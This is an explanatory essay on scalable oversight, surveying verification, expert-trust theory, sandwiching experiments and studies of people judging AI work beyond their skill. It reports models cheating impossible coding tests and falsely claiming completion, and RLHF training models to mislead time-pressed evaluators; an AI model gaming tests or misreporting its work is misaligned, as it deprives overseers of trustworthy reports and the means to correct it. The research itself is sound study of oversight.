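# Human oversight of AI output that exceeds the overseer's own competence

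## Judging work one could not have done

Human oversight of AI means judging what an AI system produces and directing what it does next. This is easiest when the overseers could have done the work themselves, or would at least recognise a mistake in it, but increasingly neither is true. For example, a programmer with no training in literary scholarship might ask a language model for a scholarly essay on *Klara and the Sun*, Kazuo Ishiguro's 2021 novel narrated by an artificial companion. The essay comes back fluent, tidy and full of terms from literary theory. The programmer must decide whether it is good, but has very little basis for judging whether a specialist would find its reading original or stale, or whether the quoted passages support that reading.

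*What use is prompting if there's ASI* (Penman, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes a public contest built around this situation. The contest is based on a suspicion, which Penman does not claim to have measured, that most people who work with language models are worse at humanities-style thinking than the models they guide. If so, asking them to produce literary scholarship lets them rehearse, on a small scale, directing a system that is more capable than they are in general.

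The overseer is the person who must judge or direct an AI system's work. The competence gap is the amount by which the system's skill at a task exceeds the overseer's. It depends on the person and the task as much as on the system, so a professor of English might face no gap when reading the programmer's essay. Scalable oversight means methods that aim to keep supervision reliable as systems become more skilled than their supervisors. A stand-in task simulates a competence gap but still allows the result to be marked independently. The essay contest is a stand-in task in which the essays are marked against a written scoring guide, or rubric.

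The reliability of a mark is how closely repeated gradings, or different graders, agree, and its validity is how well it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Two graders who both reward long words may agree on every essay, making their scores highly reliable but not very valid.

### Checking and producing

Overseers have a large advantage because checking work is often easier than producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver must try many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid, as Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The checker only has to confirm that each row, column and box holds the digits one to nine. Similarly, a mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once it is written in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, the software can check every step. The person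 running it need not follow the argument, though somebody must still confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the further example of computer code, which people can compile, run and test, although for larger systems the tests only partly show whether they work.

In these examples the standard of success is explicit and takes little skill to apply, but some work is easy to check even without an explicit standard. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, counts "whether a joke is funny" among the things that are easy to check, since human judgement is itself the standard there. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria and answers that experts agree on, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. They point out that some fuzzy tasks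 are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to specify how. The fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

A long argument can be hard to check because it may fail at a single step, so the reader has to inspect every step and also know what the writer left out. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it did. A diagnosis is tested by what happens to the patient, but that outcome comes late and is ambiguous, because patients sometimes recover under the wrong treatment. A research plan is even harder to judge, because nobody learns whether it was good until they have spent the money, and a plan that reviewers reject usually never gets tested. Specialists can also misjudge ideas in their own field. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century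 physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to give it up.

Bowkis and colleagues class writing as easy to supervise because they think people can give reliable feedback on it, while Penman's contest is based on the assumption that many people cannot. Both can be right about literary scholarship, since most readers can tell whether prose is clear, but far fewer can tell whether an interpretation of a novel is new or defensible.

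An overseer who could never find the weak step in an argument may still recognise it when shown. A commenter on the essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* observes that establishing that software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because the defender must search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. But confirming a specific flaw is quite easy once somebody has pointed it out. Much of the research on helping overseers relies on the hope that they can recognise flaws in this way.

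### Two uses of a verdict

Overseers judge AI output for two purposes. Often they are deciding whether to rely on it, for example whether to publish an essay, run code or follow medical advice. At other times they are giving feedback, and a developer trains the model on many such judgements to make it more likely to produce output like the work they approved.

A mistaken decision about whether to rely on a piece of work usually does damage in proportion to the work's importance. The programmer may publish a bad essay or throw away a good one, and the second mistake is harder to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong. If the programmer accepts the essay only because they have no basis for rejecting it, they are deferring to the system, and the result is only as good as the system. Many of these errors are corrected later, when the code crashes or a reviewer objects. Bowkis and colleagues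 consider a case without that second chance, in which AI agents do the research meant to establish that the next, more capable model is safe. If people wrongly accept a reassuring assessment, they discover the mistake after deploying the model.

Mistaken feedback spreads further because a model trained on it learns the judge's consistent errors, though random ones tend to cancel out over many examples. If judges regularly mistake confident prose for sound scholarship, training will make the prose more confident and may leave the scholarship no better. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on erroneous human labels left models performing worse than before, and others in which training on human ratings made models more convincing but no more accurate.

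Training on human approval also has a selection effect. It removes the errors that judges catch and leaves the ones they miss, so, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Bad feedback during training therefore makes it harder to decide later when to rely on a model. They also cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These figures are evidence that models produce work that looks complete when it is not, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, since a badly designed automatic test can reward the same behaviour with no human judge involved.

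### Goldman's novice

The question of reliance is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use, and cannot become an expert in time to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to trust one expert over the other, and considers five kinds of evidence.

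The novice can first look at the experts' arguments. Many of the premises will be esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and the novice is also poorly placed to judge whether they support the conclusion. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves objections standing, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman treats this sign with caution because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce it without the knowledge. Language models call for even more caution because their output is fluent whether or not it is correct.

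The novice can also ask whether other experts agree. Here Goldman's analysis is mathematical. What matters is a ratio: how likely the testimony would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose an expert asserts a claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Hearing the assertion should multiply the novice's odds on the claim by four. A second expert, equally good and fully independent, multiplies them by four again. A disciple who believes whatever the first expert believes multiplies them by one, which is to say not at all, and a thousand disciples do no better. Write H for the claim, and X and Y for the first and second expert's belief in it. The second opinion adds support only if

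P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not-H).

The second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert need not be fully independent of the first, but must be partly so.

Credentials, the third kind of evidence, are appraisals by other experts, so the same condition applies to them. The fourth kind is evidence of experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. A novice who understands nothing about oncology can still use that evidence.

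Goldman thinks the fifth kind, track record, may be the best. Novices cannot judge an expert's esoteric statements when they are made, but they can check some of them later, once anyone can see the answer. In 2001, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Novices can also see whether a repaired air conditioner works or a treated patient has recovered. Someone who is repeatedly right in advance, on questions with too many possible answers to get right by luck, must have some method that the novice lacks. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they can extend their trust to the people those experts train and vouch for. Goldman's verdict on the whole problem is "decidedly mixed".

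Levy (2024) is more pessimistic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepting that the five criteria pick out reliable experts but denying that novices can apply them well enough to settle a real dispute. Independence, for example, is hard for novices to judge. Scientists constantly and properly depend on one another for data, methods and a sense of which lines of research are no longer worth pursuing, and it takes knowledge of the particular field to tell when that dependence is excessive. Climate contrarians exploit this difficulty by granting that there is a consensus and calling it groupthink. Levy argues that the criteria help people extend trust that is already well placed to new sources, but do little for someone who has no idea whom to trust.

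Levy's objection seems weakest where everyone can see the outcome, as with the eclipse. An essay on Ishiguro can't be checked that way. Even if a model has an excellent record on problems with checkable answers, the overseer must guess how far that record carries over to literary interpretation. Agreement among models is also a poor substitute for agreement among people. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents may share weights (the numbers set during training), training data and training methods, so their errors can coincide. Asking the same model ten times therefore adds little independent evidence.

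### Two responses

Some researchers respond to the competence gap by trying to make the overseer a better judge. Others leave the overseer's ability as it is, train a model on weak or easy supervision, and hope that the model generalises beyond what the overseer could check.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test of whether a strong model can generalise well from weak supervision. At OpenAI, they trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, errors included, and compared it with the same strong model trained on correct labels. They measured the performance gap recovered, PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak), where "weak" is the weak supervisor's score, "student" is the score of the strong model trained on its labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. With scores of 60,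 70 and 80, PGR is 0.5. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an added incentive for confident predictions, but results on ChatGPT's preference data were much poorer. In the related easy-to-hard approach, the labels are good but cover only easy problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained an evaluator on easier competition mathematics and found that it could usefully score solutions to harder problems, whereas *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training on only easy or only hard data generalises poorly to other levels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on the weak-to-strong problem. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, where two human researchers had reached 0.23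 in a week. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method then reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. A trial of one leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, gained half a point, which is within noise. Canavan and colleagues stress-tested a range of easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels, and none held up reliably when, for example, the data contained some feature more conspicuous to the model than truth. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use. Computing PGR also requires correct labels, which people who face a real competence gap do not have.

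Strengthening the judge is the more familiar idea, and it is ordinary management outside AI. *Supervising unreliable experts* draws the comparison with managers who cannot do their specialists' work. They rely on peer review, exercises in which colleagues deliberately attack a plan, and reviews of what went wrong, and they learn enough along the way to ask better questions. For AI systems, the proposals include training the judges, requiring the model to point out its important decisions, splitting a task into parts that a person can check, and debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less skilled judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting will be enough for research, because some of the parts will also be matters of judgement and somebody has to combine the partial verdicts. If ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe but all share one mistaken assumption,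 the overseer has much less than ten papers' worth of evidence. Splitting is still worth doing if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they write that this is an open question for the research they have in mind.

To test whether people can judge work they could not have done, researchers need tasks where someone knows the right answer but the overseer does not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. One is research that people have already completed, but too recently for the results to be in the model's training data. The other is work that a specialist can judge and a non-specialist cannot, with the specialist grading it. What researchers call sandwiching uses this second arrangement.

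## Sandwiching experiments

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to practise overseeing superhuman systems by using models that surpass people only in some areas. Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on far more writing about illness than the people who answer medical questions on internet forums had read. But it was built to continue the text it was given, so it might imitate one of those people instead of giving the best advice it could. It was potentially more skilled than lay people but less skilled than doctors. In a sandwiching experiment, lay people try to get good advice from such a model without help from doctors, and doctors then evaluate the advice.

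In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design and tried a simplified version.

### Roles and loops

A sandwiching experiment involves non-experts, a model, and experts. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack knowledge or skill they would need to do it themselves or to check the model's work. The model has most of the knowledge and skill the task requires but does not reliably use them. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples or some extra training, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs poorly when simply asked to do the task. The experts have all the skill they need to supervise the model, and the researchers compare the non-experts' results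 with what the experts could have achieved.

The experiments run in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try different approaches until they are convinced that the model does the task reliably. The experts look at the result only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the oversight method, and the non-experts start again. The goal is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody can run the outer loop for a system that surpasses every expert.

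For the same reason, the non-experts cannot use any help from the experts before the final marking. In the medical case, they cannot ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. They have to decide for themselves when the advice is good enough, which is much of why the problem is hard.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. First, their participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it, so the experiment tested whether people could reach good answers with the model's help, not whether they could improve the model. Second, an answer key replaced the experts. This made marking easier but limited the experiment to questions with one agreed answer, which excluded tasks such as an essay on *Klara and the Sun*. Later work has applied the three roles to more open-ended tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example,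 non-experts steer a model that drafts software requirements.

### Exam questions and short stories

The 2022 experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was MMLU, which draws largely on practice tests for students and professionals and includes many questions that need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on a model that had the whole text. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the help of a chat model and then a different 100 without it.

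One person in each group far outscored the others when working alone. One scored 84% on the exam questions, compared with an average of 57% for the other four, and one scored 89% on the stories, compared with an average of 49% for the others. Both beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because they had no competence gap for the model to fill. The exclusion follows from the design, but they acknowledge that it also makes it harder to observe cases in which the model's help is useless.

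| Condition | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The weighted vote combines the four participants' answers and gives confident answers more weight. With the best prompting method, the model reasons through each question 20 times and gives the answer from the attempt that a second model rates highest.

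On each task, the average assisted participant beat the model's best score by about 10 points, closing about two-fifths of the gap between that score and the expert estimates. Compared with unassisted people, the average assisted participant scored 28 points higher on the stories and 18 points higher on the exam questions. The largest gain over unassisted people was 36 points, in the weighted vote on the stories.

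The participants wrote in their notes that they learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice separately and cleared the conversation in between, since the model tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes. With the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them. They found the model least useful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, because it tended to invent things that were not in the text. Models have improved a great deal since 2022, but a person judging a literary essay needs help with this kind of question.

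Access to the model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the weighted vote's confidence was 99%, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which no real overseer does. They improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so this feedback probably taught them little. But it did show them whether their way of questioning the model was working, which they would otherwise have had to judge without an answer key.

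### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and suggested that, on the exam questions, participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This is a simpler explanation of their success than that they cross-examined the model and caught its mistakes. Participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who ended up with the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern is only weak evidence for the simpler explanation, since people may also talk longer about harder questions. On the stories, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the length of a conversation and its success.

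Simple arithmetic shows how far such a strategy can go. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, gets 95% of those right, and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time. Together they score

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.79.

They beat the model by four points, although the person has not detected a single error in what the model wrote. If the model is right 95% of the time, the score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.95, and the gain is zero. More generally, the gain over the model alone is

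k(a − m),

where k is the share of questions the person knows, a is the person's accuracy on them, and m is the model's accuracy on those same questions. As models improve, m approaches a and the gain disappears, even though the person is as knowledgeable as before. Once m exceeds a, people lose accuracy by trusting themselves.

The same arithmetic comes close to the 2022 exam result. The questions had four choices, so a person who answered 46% of them from knowledge, with 95% accuracy, and guessed the rest at random would score about 57%, as the unassisted participants did. If that person deferred to the model instead of guessing, and the model was right 57.2% of the time, as it was when asked directly, the pair would score about 75%. The assisted participants averaged 75.4%. For the stories, the calculation gives 71%, and the actual score was 76.8%. These rough estimates assume that people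 can tell which answers they know. They rise to 79% for the exam and 76% for the stories if the model performed as well in conversation as it did with the best prompting method. Deference could therefore explain the whole exam result and much or all of the reading result, but the calculation does not show that it did.

The formula also restates Goldman's point about second opinions, since a person adds most by knowing things that the model does not. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) develops the theory for people who combine the model's evidence with their own. Someone who weighed both perfectly would never do worse than either source alone, and would do better unless the model's evidence already contained everything in the person's. But people may count shared evidence twice or trust the model too much or too little, and a more capable model can then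 make the person and model together less accurate.

### Questions few participants could answer

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, a constructed language. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand and chosen each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly. Participants scored 55% alone, little better than chance, and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its original answers.

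The overall score combines two opposite effects. Each participant had one question that the model had originally got wrong, 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right. But a total of 71% implies that they also got about 100 of the other 576 questions wrong, although the model had answered those correctly. They were about twice as likely to depart from the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference. They still lost accuracy overall because the model's correct answers were three times as common as its wrong ones.

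In some of the 72 successes, participants had not detected an error. In 20, GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. The rest included slips and lucky guesses.

Half of the participants had first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, much like a single round of debate. These participants moved less towards the model's original answer than the others did. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Overall they scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no significant advantage.

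The second study gave people more time and let them use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of questions they might research to check its answer. Freelancers with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. The list may have been poor, since specialists thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a non-expert.

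More worryingly, online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Participants who received $15 for each correct answer showed the same effect. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and confirming some of them may have made people surer of the conclusion.

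Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The result gives no sign that reading a usually correct answer first helped people who had 20 minutes and a search engine, though ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers lowered the others' scores.

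### Studies from 2026

Newer models have widened the competence gap. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared more than 420 lay people with GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The model scored 68.9%, and majority votes among the people scored 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have raised the model's score by at most about nine points. The best rule tested, which used both the model's and the people's confidence, raised it by 0.4 points. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when a person should take over.

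Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's correct answers. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model had got right but only 5.3 on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

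They also tried splitting each question into parts and asking people mainly about the parts the model was unsure of. This helped with some reading and research questions but did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model produced sub-questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Bowkis and colleagues' doubts about splitting concern the parts that still need judgement, but here the parts did not include the question that mattered.

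Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) also ran something close to a real trial of Cotra's health example. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, they asked 1,298 people in the UK to identify the condition and choose a course of action in ten medical scenarios. Those who had help from a language model did worse than the models did alone, and Bean and colleagues concluded that people are better off searching online or using their own judgement. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found, according to Nature Asia (2026), that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes misled them. Some of the loss therefore occurred before there was any answer to judge, because people did not know what to tell the model.

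Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar loss alongside a large benefit. On three of the four biology tests for which they had expert scores, novices with language models outperformed experts who had only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, which a comparison with only unassisted people would not have shown.

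Some human-AI teams outperform their best member. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, compared with slightly more than a third for the people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each team. The teams most often succeeded when people replaced a wrong first guess with a correct AI answer, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from those of both AI partners. People could see when the two AI systems disagreed, a warning that someone using a single model doesn't get.

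*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies reviewers who checked the requirements for judgments against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant generally did better than the assistant alone or unassisted reviewers, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers had got right, but these losses were smaller than the gains. This work is easier to supervise than an essay or a research plan because legal requirements give the reviewer something definite to check.

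These results agree with a meta-analysis of 106 earlier experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Overseers who face a competence gap are by definition in the second situation.

### Testing against deference

To show that an oversight method works, researchers have to compare its score with the score people would get by always deferring to the model. Unassisted people are too easy a baseline, because anyone who copies a better-informed model will beat them. Some debate experiments have used another easy baseline, a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it scores only 50%. Recchia and colleagues recommend also comparing a method with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer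 it chooses and is therefore usually right.

An oversight method may score higher than simply deferring to the model only because people already knew some of the answers. To check for this, researchers can record each person's answer and confidence before showing them the model's answer, as Recchia and colleagues did. They can then calculate what that person would have scored by keeping the answers they were confident in and deferring to the model on the rest. The method has to beat this score too before researchers can conclude that it helps people find errors.

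Researchers also need to report results separately for the cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. On two-choice questions, overruling the model raises accuracy only if

(share of wrong answers overruled) / (share of right answers overruled) > p / (1 − p),

where p is the model's overall accuracy. With a model that is right 75% of the time, people must be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. In Recchia and colleagues' first study the ratio was about two. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it has to exceed 19, so people whose judgement improved the results of a weak model can make those of a strong one worse without becoming any less perceptive.

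Both shares matter because a person who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects every correct answer. Readers can also use the two shares to apply their own standards. If wrongly accepting a safety assessment would be far worse than wrongly rejecting one, it may be worth overruling the model even when this lowers overall accuracy.

Accurate models make these shares harder to measure. A model that is right 95% of the time gives only about 50 wrong answers in every 1,000. Researchers can add wrong answers to the test, but participants who notice will become more suspicious than people overseeing a model that is nearly always right.

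## Steering work beyond one's own skill

People who cannot reliably mark a piece of work can still influence how a model produces it. The programmer who wants an essay on *Klara and the Sun* can set its purpose and audience, rule out plot summary, ask why a quotation matters, choose between three proposed arguments and decide whether to request another draft. The programmer is better placed than the model to make the decisions that depend on what the programmer wants. Other decisions, such as picking the argument that a specialist would find original, need skill the programmer lacks. Deciding when to stop also requires judging quality, so steering never fully replaces marking.

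### Choosing from options

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* describes a method that asks non-experts mainly for the easier kind of decision. They steer a model as it writes a requirements document, which sets out what a website should do before anyone builds it. The user starts with a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The model splits the task into a tree with five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as speed and compatibility, business rules, and user experience. Each branch divides further until it reaches specific topics.

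The model then takes the topics one at a time. It asks the user to select or rank options instead of writing requirements, and the user can also reply "don't care" or "don't know". The model summarises the answers as preferences, adds them to a running record and revises the rest of the tree to fit. Once it has covered every topic, it writes the document from the whole record.

In one session, a real user wanted a tool to monitor a website's speed and send alerts. The model asked how sensitive the alerts should be, what should count as "slow", and which regions mattered, and it recommended an answer to each question. The user accepted the first two recommendations, including one to let the system decide what counted as "slow", and overrode the third to ask for global coverage. Recommendations make the questions easier to answer, but they also let users defer to the model while appearing to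 steer it.

To score the method, the researchers prepared 37 test cases from real websites. For each case, language models wrote a detailed requirements document to represent the user's hidden intention. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert user and answered questions based on those requirements. Another language model played the expert evaluator and measured the share of the hidden requirements that the finished document met.

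| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Options in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The researchers report an improvement of up to 54%, measured on Gemini 2.5 Pro against free conversation. Compared with asking no questions, the method improved scores by 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and under 4% for Claude. Free conversation lowered the scores of both Gemini and Claude, so talking to the user is not enough to improve a document. When the researchers tested parts of the method separately, closed questions alone improved the section on core functions by 4.7%, and carrying answers forward through the tree brought a gain of 11.7%.

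The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. On questions where human annotators agreed with each other, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer as them only 68% of the time. It also had a detailed document to answer from, whereas a real beginner may have no view on whether a monitoring tool should filter its data by internet provider, and asking questions cannot draw out an intention they never had. The trial with real users had one participant, who worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as the questioning went on.

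The score also measures how closely the document matches what the user wanted, and a user can want the wrong thing. If the hidden document omits a necessary security measure, omitting it from the finished document does not lower the score. The researchers warn that accumulated preferences can amplify an early misunderstanding, and they do not intend the method for safety-critical work. If the programmer used the method for the essay, it could establish the preferred tone, scope and theme, but it would not show whether the interpretation was good.

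### Training on approval

The same researchers also trained the model that asks the questions, penalising it whenever a simulated user answered "don't care". With GPT-5 writing the documents, this raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629. When they also rewarded the model for matching the hidden document, the score reached 0.659, so most of the improvement depended on having that document as an answer key.

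Approval of answers is a riskier signal than interest in questions, since it may reward a model for being convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues did this with questions about the QuALITY stories, using two reward models. For programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

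Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story or ten minutes to judge a program. Training had raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers had barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one story reward model, from 47% to 70% with the other, and from 30% to 48% for programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

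Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems. During training, the software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model lacked the information to answer. The reward model was given none of the story. Since neither model could tell a right answer from a wrong one, the training could reward little except plausible writing.

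Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with one of the story reward models. They restored the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but it may not fully explain why the original model became less accurate as its reward rose.

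Wen and colleagues defended the restrictions as a realistic picture of evaluators with little time to check. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the story from the judge, but a weaker one for withholding it from the model. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both, so their experiment does not show what would happen if only the model could read it, which would be closer to a real competence gap. They also did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although the software had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They accept that training on user feedback has rewarded misleading behaviour in deployed systems. But the large effects in the 2024 experiment are no longer good evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

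### Finishing and understanding

Unlike simulated users, real users get tired and run out of time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work with an AI agent. They all used the same agent on the same data-science assignment, which an employer had previously given to job applicants. They had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The researchers classified eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on participants' ratings of their own skills and experience.

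The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. When the agent did this without guidance, it tended to define leavers by the same measurements it then used to predict them. For example, a program that labels everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver can "predict" departures from meeting attendance almost perfectly without learning anything about who leaves. This error, called label leakage, produced meaningless accuracy figures of around 90% or more.

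Participants who made more of the decisions themselves completed less of the assignment (a rank correlation of −0.59) but understood the result better (0.73). One designer sent only two prompts, one containing the whole assignment and one asking whether the result met all the requirements. The resulting notebook was complete, but the designer could not explain how its model worked. A data scientist who checked the work step by step answered every question about it correctly but completed only an eighth of the assignment.

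Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more finished more but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, while experts more often left work unfinished so they could scrutinise what the agent had done. The trade-off between finishing and understanding is clear in their data, but the difference in validity is small, with experts' notebooks averaging 59% and novices' 50%. Participants who understood their work well also scored higher on validity than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Label leakage affected the models of seven of the nine novices who built one and four of the six experts, and none of those eleven people noticed it.

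Expertise helped most when people took the time to use it. Three of the experts scored zero on understanding, including one who handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Two novices had the agent check its own work or had several agents criticise one another, and both ended up with complete notebooks but missed the leakage. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their results, although those results were no better than other people's.

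Twenty people from one company are too few to settle much, and Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The time limit may also exaggerate the disadvantage of being careful, because the original job applicants had several days. But a deadline is a normal part of supervising work, and the agent could extend a notebook faster than most participants could understand it.

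### Stronger people and stronger models

A person who steers badly may do worse than one who leaves the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that Recchia and colleagues cite, covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments dating from January 2020 to June 2023. Its results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, so a value of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation.

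People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When the people were stronger than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

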